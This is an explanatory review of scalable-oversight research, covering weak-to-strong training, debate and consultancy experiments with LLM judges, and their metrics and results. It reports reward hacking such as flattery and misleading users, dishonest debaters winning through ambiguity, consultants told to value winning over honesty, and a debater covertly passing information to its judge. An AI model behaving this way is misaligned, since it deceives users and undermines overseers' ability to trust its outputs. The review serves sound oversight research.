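# Mixed and disappointing results in AI laboratories' scalable oversight experiments

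## What were these experiments trying to find out?

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker machines, can correctly judge and train AI systems more capable than themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds that a good method has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran a large test of such methods. In December 2023 OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones. In July 2024 DeepMind had language models argue in front of a weaker model that acted as judge. Both results fell short of what the researchers had hoped for. OpenAI's large models showed only part of their ability, and DeepMind's debates helped the judge on only some kinds of task.

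The concern behind both tests comes from the standard method of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read several responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of response more common. The reward model saves human time, since nobody could read every response in a long training run, but it learned what counts as good or bad from people's choices.

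*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the paper on OpenAI's experiment, describes RLHF as very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. Its example of where RLHF breaks down is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. The reviewer could still choose the answer they prefer, and the reward model would still learn from that choice.

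Mistakes of this sort do more damage than random noise. Training reinforces an output that wrongly earns a high score as much as one that deserves it, so the model drifts towards whatever its evaluator overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a later DeepMind paper on training with an AI judge in place of human raters, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) name flattery, bragging and misleading the user as typical results. They also point out that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model, which is the situation people would face with a system smarter than they are.

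*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already sorted tasks by how much a person can contribute. In the first group are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. In the second are tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well. The paper's example is a robot with an unfamiliar body doing a backflip, and RLHF suits tasks of this kind. In the third group, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, even with an explanation attached, because the flaw is too subtle to spot without help. Scalable oversight is mostly about this third group.

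### A weak model in place of people

Oversight methods are difficult to test on tasks that are truly beyond people, because the experimenter needs to know whether the supervisor reached the right verdict and nobody can check.

One way round this is to pick a task where the model beats ordinary people but not experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, developed it under the name "sandwiching". Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and experts then check how well the non-experts did. The non-experts stand for humanity in the future, and the experts supply the answers that humanity would lack.

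The DeepMind and OpenAI experiments went further and removed the human participants. DeepMind's debate study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), replaced the experts with ground truth, the known correct answers to existing test questions. It replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, which are cheaper than people and allow faster experiments. In both labs' experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the future system, and the researchers score the outcome against the known answers.

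The strong model must not learn from the correct answers while researchers test the method. Mathematics is convenient for such tests because a program can check the final answers. In the 2026 DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues could check every one this way, but they kept the answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. The problems these methods are meant for would have no answer key. If they had one, developers could train on it directly and would not need an AI judge.

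Experimenters also have to ensure that the system has an advantage over its supervisor. Irving and colleagues, writing when most AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, suggested giving the system information that the judge cannot see, so that extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning. Later studies did this by letting the debating models read an article that was hidden from the judge, a setup known as information asymmetry. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues thought this was too narrow on its own, because future systems will presumably reason better than people as well as know more. They therefore added questions where the judge and debaters see the same material and differ only in ability.

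These experiments are evidence about people overseeing a superintelligence only as far as that situation resembles a much smaller model overseeing GPT-4. GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, and a small language model does not necessarily make mistakes where a person would.

### Better supervision, or better use of bad supervision

The two laboratories approached the problem differently. Debate is meant to improve the supervision itself. A weak judge hears arguments before deciding, in the hope that its verdicts become accurate enough to train on. Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervision flawed and relies on the strong model to generalize correctly from labels that are partly wrong. The Alignment Forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes the two methods as orthogonal approaches to the same problem.

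Some researchers use "scalable oversight" only for methods that strengthen the overseer, and treat weak-to-strong training as separate. Another forum post, *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, points out that the term ought to cover both if it is defined more broadly, as methods for humans to supervise superhuman models. The broad definition is more useful for comparing the experiments, because both kinds test whether a weak supervisor can be enough.

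Burns and colleagues argue that a strong model could outdo a weak supervisor even when trained on that supervisor's labels, mistakes included, because the supervisor doesn't have to teach it anything new. A large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text. If it can write complicated code, they reason, it probably also has some internal grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. The labels then only have to indicate which of the things it already knows is wanted. A related post by one of the paper's co-authors, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, gives truth as an example. Researchers would train a model on questions that people can answer, if imperfectly, and hope that it learns the concept "true" and applies it to questions that people cannot answer.

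A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels may learn to predict what the supervisor would say instead of learning the intended concept. Predicting the supervisor fits the labels even better, since it also accounts for the errors. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, identifies the critical question as whether the strong model follows the supervisor's underlying intent or copies the mistakes. In debate, the risk is instead that a persuasive argument for a false answer beats a sound argument for the true one.

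### The theoretical case for debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's errors. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bob's plan fails because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, not compare everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and training agents to win should make them honest.

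A result from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives the idea some mathematical backing. Let the judge be an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, roughly meaning that it is fast. Alone, *H* can decide only the problems in the class P. If one powerful agent hands it a solution to check, it can deal with NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With two agents alternating for polynomially many turns, the question becomes whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until *H* accepts:

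∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

With perfect play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

For example, Alice might claim a total for the prime numbers up to some enormous limit, and another for those in the lower half of the range. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, Bob again picks the false part, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about *n* rounds. The judge can catch a false total with some addition and subtraction and one primality test, though it could never count the primes itself.

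Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and it depends on the strong assumptions that the agents play optimally and that the judge never errs on the final small step. Human judges may hold on to what they already believed, or fail to follow the argument at all. Irving and colleagues suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people are above it. Their own trial was encouraging but very simple. A small image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. However, the players could only reveal real pixels, while debaters who use language can make false statements.

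A correct verdict may also not be enough. Holland and colleagues show in a mathematical model of debate that an agent can win while also passing the judge information about an unrelated matter through its choice among acceptable statements. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The laboratory experiments do not address this because they measure only whether the answer was right, not what else the judge came to believe.

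### What would have counted as success

Debate is naturally compared with direct question answering, where the judge answers alone. If a debate between two stronger models leaves the judge no more accurate than it was alone, the debate has added nothing. Where the setup hides an article from the judge, the same judge's accuracy after reading the article provides an upper reference point. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge that has not read the article, and ideally a score that matches or beats the judge that has. Questions with no hidden text allow only the comparison with direct question answering. The judge already has all the material, so any gain has to come from better reasoning.

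Researchers also compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question that model. Beating consultancy is weaker evidence for debate because consultancy is easy to beat. In the standard version, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge hears no opposing argument.

Weak-to-strong experiments use three scores. The first belongs to the weak supervisor. Then comes the strong student, the large model after training on the weak supervisor's labels. The last is the strong ceiling, which is what the same large model scores after training on ground truth. The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

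PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, meaning that the student has closed half the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it did worse. A PGR near 1 is full success, because the flawed labels drew out about as much ability as perfect ones would have. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Anthropic's 2026 work on the problem by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, still defines the measure this way.

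PGR is a ratio, however, and it hides the size of the gain.

| Comparison | Lower score (%) | Method's score (%) | Ceiling (%) | Gain (points) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, wide gap | 60 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Invented example, narrow gap | 78 | 79 | 80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI image test, weaker student | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI image test, stronger student | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 0.42 |
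| DeepMind debate training, 2026 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 2.1 | 0.45 |

The two invented cases have the same PGR, but the gain in the wide case is ten times the gain in the narrow one. The PGR in the narrow case is also much more sensitive to measurement error. An error of half a point in the student's score would change it by 0.25, compared with 0.025 in the wide case.

The image tests come from a side experiment by Burns and colleagues, in which an old image classifier, AlexNet, labelled photographs for two newer vision models. The stronger student gained nearly twice as many points as the weaker one and ended up more accurate, but its PGR was lower because its ceiling was so much higher.

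DeepMind's score of 0.45 can't be compared directly with a 0.45 from an OpenAI-style experiment because the two are measured from different baselines. OpenAI-style experiments start from a weak supervisor's score, while Kenton and colleagues started from the peak accuracy of a model they had trained with the same AI judge but without debate. Their score means that debate achieved 45% of the remaining possible improvement, a gain of about two percentage points.

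## What did DeepMind's 2024 debate study find?

In DeepMind's study, debate helped weak judges mainly when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When everyone had the same material, judges did about as well with a debate as they did answering alone, and two of the four did worse. Debate also beat consultancy, but that was an easier comparison.

An earlier reading-comprehension experiment had given Kenton and colleagues some reason to hope for better results. Quanta Magazine reports that AI judges in that experiment picked the right answer 76% of the time after a debate between persuasive models and 54% of the time without one. The researchers wanted to know whether debate would also help with mathematics, logic, science and pictures.

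### Nine tasks and four judges

The researchers built nine tasks from existing question sets and sampled 128 questions for each. Every question had two possible answers, so a judge who guessed would score about 50%. When the original question had more than two choices, they kept the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one. With all its variations, the study took about five million calls to language models.

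Three of the tasks are extractive, meaning the debaters take their evidence from a text that the judge cannot see. QuALITY has questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a judge may already know some of those facts. GPQA has very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the debaters' text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. One debater therefore has to defend a wrong answer using a text that explains the right one.

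The five closed tasks have no article. GPQA appears again, without the expert's explanation, so the researchers could compare the same kind of question with and without hidden information. MMLU consists of school and college exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. PrOntoQA tests logic with made-up statements such as "Fae is a cat". Its wrong answers are correct chains of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. GSM8KQA consists of school mathematics problems with answers written as code. One sample question is how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if 8 pages take 20 minutes. The judge must choose between two short programs, only one of which calculates the right answer (five hours).

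The ninth task, MMMU, is multimodal, which here means that its college-level questions combine text and images. Judge and debaters all see the images.

Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, did the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 judged about equally well, better than Gemma 7B but worse than Pro 1.5. The two middle judges are the most informative about scalable oversight because they are weaker than the debaters but can still follow an argument. When Pro 1.5 judges copies of itself on a closed task, it has no disadvantage. Only Pro 1.5 among the judges could process images, so the multimodal task had no weak judge.

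### One question under each protocol

One BoolQ question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The correct answer is no. According to the article, the cystic duct joins another duct to form the common bile duct.

In direct question answering, the judge simply picks "true" or "false", in one version without the article and in another after reading it.

For consultancy, the DeepMind researchers run the question twice, telling the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5, to argue for "true" in one run and "false" in the other. The consultant makes its case in at most 150 words and the judge asks questions about it. After three rounds, the judge picks an answer. The consultant's instructions describe winning as "the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

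In debate, two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, named Alice and Bob, argue opposite sides. In the transcript Kenton and colleagues print, the debater for "true" quotes the sentence about the two ducts joining and argues that the cystic duct is therefore part of the common bile duct and essentially the same thing. The debater for "false" quotes the same sentence and points out that two things that merge into a third are separate from it. A program checks whether each quotation matches the article word for word and shows the judge the result. It marks the quotation for "true" as unverified because some words were left out.

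Both debaters write at the same time in each round and see only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. In the second round they are told to attack the flaws in the opponent's case, and in the third to answer the opponent's criticisms. At each turn the model writes four drafts and selects the most persuasive one. It can plan in private, and the judge sees only the finished argument.

The researchers reused existing conversations for open consultancy and open debate. They looked up which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked the question directly with access to the article. If that answer was "false", the consultancy in which it argued for "false" counted as open consultancy, and the debater for "false" became the "protagonist" of an open debate.

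### Results by task and judge

Kenton and colleagues chart the judges' accuracy but don't print the values, so p-values are the most exact figures available. A p-value here is the chance of an accuracy gap at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally good. To estimate it, the researchers randomly swapped the two protocols' results on individual questions, repeated this 10,000 times, and counted how often a gap at least that large appeared. They treated p-values below 0.05 as significant.

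| Judge | Extractive: debate vs. judge without article | Closed: debate vs. judge alone | Multimodal: debate vs. judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

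On the extractive tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than without any help, but every judge did better still when it simply read the article. Even a weak model made better use of the text than of two stronger models' arguments about it. This matters less than it may seem for overseeing future systems, since there will often be no article to give the judge, but it shows that much of the article's information did not reach the judge through debate.

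The closed tasks are the more important test because the judge's only handicap there is lower ability. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (p = 0.037), but this is modest evidence because the researchers made the same comparison for four judges. The Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running several tests, would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Gemini Pro 1.0, a judge of similar ability, showed no significant difference. Chance could easily put two similar judges on either side of 0.05, so there is little point in asking why only one gained. Kenton and colleagues interpret the two results together as showing a small benefit or none, which seems right.

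The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Pro 1.5, both did worse on closed tasks after a debate than alone. The researchers think Gemma 7B is too weak to learn much from the arguments. They don't count Pro 1.5's result as evidence about scalable oversight because it is as capable as the debaters, but the result still shows that a debate can make a judge less accurate.

The multimodal result is hard to interpret because it rests on one task of 128 questions, compared with 640 for the closed tasks together. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way with 128 questions and about 3.4 points with 640. Testing both protocols on the same questions reduces the noise, but a moderate benefit or harm could still have gone unnoticed.

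To find out how debates fail, the researchers read 24 transcripts from closed tasks in which Gemini Pro 1.5, as judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 transcripts from the logic task, PrOntoQA, the judge made a logical error of its own, and in the other the honest debater argued badly. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case, but the judge failed to act on it.

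The 12 failures on TruthfulQA were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answer. In two debates the honest debater argued poorly. In two others the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In another the judge made a logical error, and the last question couldn't be settled without outside information. These counts show that a debater can refute a lie and still lose, but they don't measure how often judges ignore a sound rebuttal, because the researchers selected only failures.

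### Why consultancy is easy to beat

Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, although the evidence is weaker for multimodal tasks. The paper's main text describes consultancy as significantly worse on these tasks, but an appendix says the difference does not have a low p-value.

The result sounds better than it is, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Let *a* be how often the judge agrees with a consultant who defends the correct answer, and *b* how often it agrees with one who defends the wrong answer. The judge's accuracy is then:

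accuracy = ½ · *a* + ½ · (1 − *b*)

If a consultant is equally convincing whether it argues for the right or the wrong answer, the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Suppose a judge gets 75% of questions right alone, but agrees with any consultant 80% of the time. With a consultant, it gets 80% right when the consultant argues for the correct answer and 20% when it argues for the wrong one, so its accuracy falls to (80 + 20) / 2 = 50%. A debate can also mislead a judge, but one debater always defends the correct answer.

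A sceptical judge can still do well under consultancy. In one TruthfulQA transcript, the consultant had to argue that an AI program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for a source and the names of the program and the player. The consultant named only a program, Handtalk, from the 1990s, and said such records might be hard to find. The judge asked whether the consultant was unable to provide the information, got another vague reply, and chose 2016, the correct answer in the answer key. This judge was Gemini Pro 1.5, though, and the consultant was defending a claim it could not back up.

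In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael traces this harsh baseline to an earlier experiment with human debaters and judges, where it also had a floor of 50%. Because the expert is assigned right and wrong answers equally often, a judge can't score well just by trusting the expert. Kenton and colleagues describe the baseline as a simulation of the worst case for RLHF, in which human feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

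*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also has the same structure as ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But in standard consultancy the model is told to defend the wrong answer half the time. A capable chatbot that answers freely is usually right, so trusting it works much better than trusting the consultant in the experiment. Beating standard consultancy is therefore little evidence that debate would improve on how people use AI now.

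### When the model chooses its own side

The open protocols come closer to normal use. Open consultancy comes from a forum post of the same name (Roger, 2024) about getting answers from AI systems that may be scheming, or hiding their real aims. Roger argues that developers can safely let such a system choose which answer to defend, as long as they train it to be as convincing as possible.

In the DeepMind study, Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen the correct answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones. Kenton and colleagues found that under open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model's choice was right or wrong.

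An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the consultant is right on 84 of 100 questions and the judge agrees with it 85% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. On average, the judge approves 71.4 correct answers and 13.6 wrong ones, so 16% of the approved answers are wrong. This is the same error rate as for all of the consultant's answers, so the judge's approval doesn't make an answer any more likely to be correct.

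More generally, if the consultant is right with probability *c*, the share of wrong answers among those the judge approves is:

*b*(1 − *c*) / [*a c* + *b*(1 − *c*)]

When *a* equals *b*, they cancel and leave 1 − *c*, the consultant's own error rate. If *c* is 71%, the multimodal figure, then 29% of approved answers would be wrong, however often the judge approves.

The judge's score alone doesn't show this. In the example, the judge scores 73.8%, but a judge who accepted every answer would score 84%. The judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, and since most answers are right, most of the rejections are mistakes.

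In open debate, the judge sided with the protagonist less often overall than in open consultancy. It was much better at noticing when the protagonist had chosen the wrong answer, but it also rejected more correct answers. The second column below adds invented figures for such a judge, who agrees with 78% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones.

| Invented example, 100 questions | Open consultancy | Open debate |
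|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees when the answer is right | 85% | 78% |
| Judge agrees when the answer is wrong | 85% | 50% |
| Correct answers approved | 71.4 | 65.5 |
| Wrong answers approved | 13.6 | 8.0 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 16% | 11% |
| Correct answers rejected | 12.6 | 18.5 |
| Judge's accuracy | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The two judges in the table are almost equally accurate, but only the approvals of the one on the right would be useful for training. If a model were rewarded for each approval, a typical mistake would earn as much reward as a typical correct answer under consultancy, but less under debate. This difference, which overall accuracy does not show, is the study's best argument for debate.

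Debate did less well on actual accuracy. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, while weaker judges again did better under open consultancy. Whether debate is preferable thus depends on how much worse it is to approve a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Kenton and colleagues think noticing wrong answers is perhaps what matters most when training a powerful system.

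These are corrected results. A reader's comment on the forum post announcing the study led the researchers to check their code, and they found they had selected transcripts by the weak judge's own answer instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues' revision of 11 July 2024 mainly raised the reported accuracy under open consultancy, which made debate look worse by comparison.

The reader was Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy. In the same comment thread, he said he was not surprised that it failed to catch the consultant's mistakes, since its purpose is to bring out what a model believes. That can be valuable when the AI knows more than its supervisor and might lie. By design, all the wrong answers in this part of the study were ones that Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly. The results are therefore about catching honest mistakes and do not show how either protocol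 would do against deliberate deception. Roger also asked whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible would argue for what it thinks is true or for whatever is easiest to defend, which cannot be learned by prompting a model to play a role.

Kenton and colleagues add that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average, which makes its mistakes harder for the judge to spot. They also suggest a version of open debate in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree. In the version they ran, the other debater always had to oppose the protagonist, even when the protagonist was plainly right. This may be one reason judges rejected so many correct answers.

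### Changes that made little difference

The researchers repeated the main experiment, changing one setting at a time, to test whether a poor choice of setup had worsened debate's results. They found that it mostly had not.

The most interesting of these tests cut the debate from three rounds to one, which had no significant effect on accuracy. Because both debaters write at the same time, a one-round debate contains two opening statements and no rebuttals. This is awkward for the theory of debate, which relies on exchanges between the debaters to expose false claims, as in the example with the prime numbers. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign, and suggest that trained debaters might learn to make better use of the later rounds.

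They say the same about their test of the debaters' drafts. Having the model write one draft per turn, instead of choosing the best of four, did not substantially lower the judge's accuracy. Picking the most persuasive of several drafts approximates training a model to persuade, with less compute, so the researchers had hoped it would help.

Giving the judge six worked examples brought no significant improvement. With the examples, Gemma 7B stopped giving usable answers on three of the tasks when it judged debates, probably because the prompt had become too long. Asking judges to reason in writing before they decided (chain of thought) either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning attends less to the debaters' better reasoning.

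Having the debaters take turns instead of writing simultaneously also made no difference, even though it gave the second speaker the last word. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the list, more so in debates than under the other protocols. Randomising the order of the answers keeps this bias from favouring the correct one on average, but it doesn't make the judge more attentive.

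### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

An oversight method should keep working, and ideally improve, as the supervised AI gets better. To test this, the researchers had five debaters argue against one another: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 using the best of four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings, each limited to opening statements, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged them.

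They then gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If debater *i* has rating *Eᵢ* and debater *j* has rating *Eⱼ*, the expected share of debates that *i* wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*Eⱼ* − *Eᵢ*)/500))

On this scale, a debater with a 100-point lead wins about 61% of the time. The rating measures only how often a debater persuades the judge. More persuasive debaters don't necessarily make the judge more accurate, since skill at arguing can help either side win.

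On extractive tasks, judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On closed tasks, ratings and judge accuracy both varied less from debater to debater. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when the debaters have information the judges cannot get any other way.

The researchers also gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer and one for those in which it defended the wrong answer. All five models did better with the correct answer, which supports the basic claim of debate that the truth is easier to defend. But for debate to remain safe with very capable systems, that advantage should at least hold, and preferably grow, as debaters improve. The advantage seemed to grow slightly on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Earlier work on the QuALITY stories found a clearer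 increase, but that result may not carry over to other tasks.

The ratings may be somewhat distorted. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than one would expect from its general ability, and the researchers speculate that models prefer arguments from their own model family.

### What the study could not test

The experiments were inference-only, meaning the researchers prompted the models to debate but did not train them to. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only once debaters have finished training against the judge and learned which arguments win. Without that training, the debates may have been less useful than they could be, and the models may not have shown tricks that training would teach. Kenton and colleagues thought it sensible to study prompted debate before attempting the training. DeepMind went on to train debaters in its 2026 study.

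The judges had no special training either. The researchers suspect that ordinary training better prepares a model to answer questions than to judge arguments, which would put debate at a disadvantage against direct question answering.

Another limitation may have worked in debate's favour. Developers had already trained all the debating models with RLHF to be honest, among other things. Such models may argue less forcefully for a falsehood, making it easier for an honest opponent to win. The effect does not appear overwhelming in the transcripts. In one TruthfulQA debate, the debater with a clearly wrong answer defended it vigorously by attacking the premises of the question, though it lost. The researchers proposed repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

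The study had no human judges, and the debaters were far from superhuman at many things. Each question had only two options, and the arguments were short enough for a small model to read. Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people will be able to follow and accurately judge arguments from a system smarter than they are.

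## Why did debate help on some tasks and not on others?

Debate seems to help when it gives judges useful information they could not easily have found alone. In the reading-comprehension experiments, this was a quotation from a story the judge could not see. In a 2026 experiment with programming problems and logic puzzles, it was a flaw in a proposed answer. It is less clear why some judges fail to use that information. Researchers have blamed weak judges, the habits of language models and the adversarial format itself, but most experiments changed several of these at once.

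### Hidden information

Two early experiments with human judges found no benefit. Both used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that DeepMind later included in its study. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read a story and argue for either a right or a wrong answer, with up to three short extracts as evidence. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story, which was about 5,000 words long, to choose between two answers. Depending on the round, they had the story alone, the story and the extracts, or the story, the extracts and the arguments. They were most accurate when they had the extracts but no arguments.

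The writers in that experiment never replied to each other, so an exchange might have worked better. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and selected more capable judges. Under the ordinary payment scheme, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they had the story and extracts, and 72.2% when they also read both rounds of argument, a difference that was not statistically significant.

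The first clear success came a year later. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. The judges saw only the passages of the story that debaters chose to quote, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. Nearly all of them had started out close to 50-50 between the two answers, so they learned a lot from the debates. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit disappeared: judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy.

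Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where earlier experiments had failed. Their debates could go on for longer, their judges could ask questions, and their judges had no access to the story. Later results favour the third explanation. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Their AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and DeepMind's judges did not benefit from extra rounds either. However, none of these tests reproduced the open-ended debates of 2023, in which a debater always had to expect another reply.

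Khan and colleagues ran the experiment that encouraged DeepMind. Their AI judges scored 48% with no help, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. Quanta Magazine gives 54% as the score without a debate, but that is the consultancy figure. A judge that had read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score with no help. The experiment was designed so that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text.

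They also tested which part of the debate helped. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, they compared debates in which the debaters could only quote the story, only argue, or do both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered its accuracy because free text gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. This agrees with the 2022 results, where judges already had extracts and the arguments added nothing.

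However, quoting more of the story does not always help the judge. Human consultants in the 2023 experiment revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% for debaters, but their judges still did worse. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get them to reveal the key passage, which an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to quote.

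Debate seems to do more than pass on text that the judge can't see. DeepMind found almost no benefit from debate on closed tasks, where the judge sees everything, but a later study found large gains on tasks with no hidden text.

### A critic better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a different form of debate. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker judge then labels the solution right or wrong. All three see the full problem, and no model has to defend a position it considers false. The baseline, open consultancy, has the same proposer but no critic. The tasks are 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids.

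To avoid rewarding judges that approve everything, the researchers used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For each of the two labels, they calculate:

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of solutions that correctly receive the label, FP the number that receive it wrongly, and FN the number that should have received it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge labels all 100 "right", its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is about 0.44.

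| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked the solution, consultancy | Judge checked the solution, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
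| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five critic-judge pairs. In those three, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when the judge saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

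For the last two columns, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the others had written. In the three successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the reviewed cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate, where it tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it.

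Where debate helped, the judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. This is a better result than DeepMind found in open debate, where judges also rejected more correct answers.

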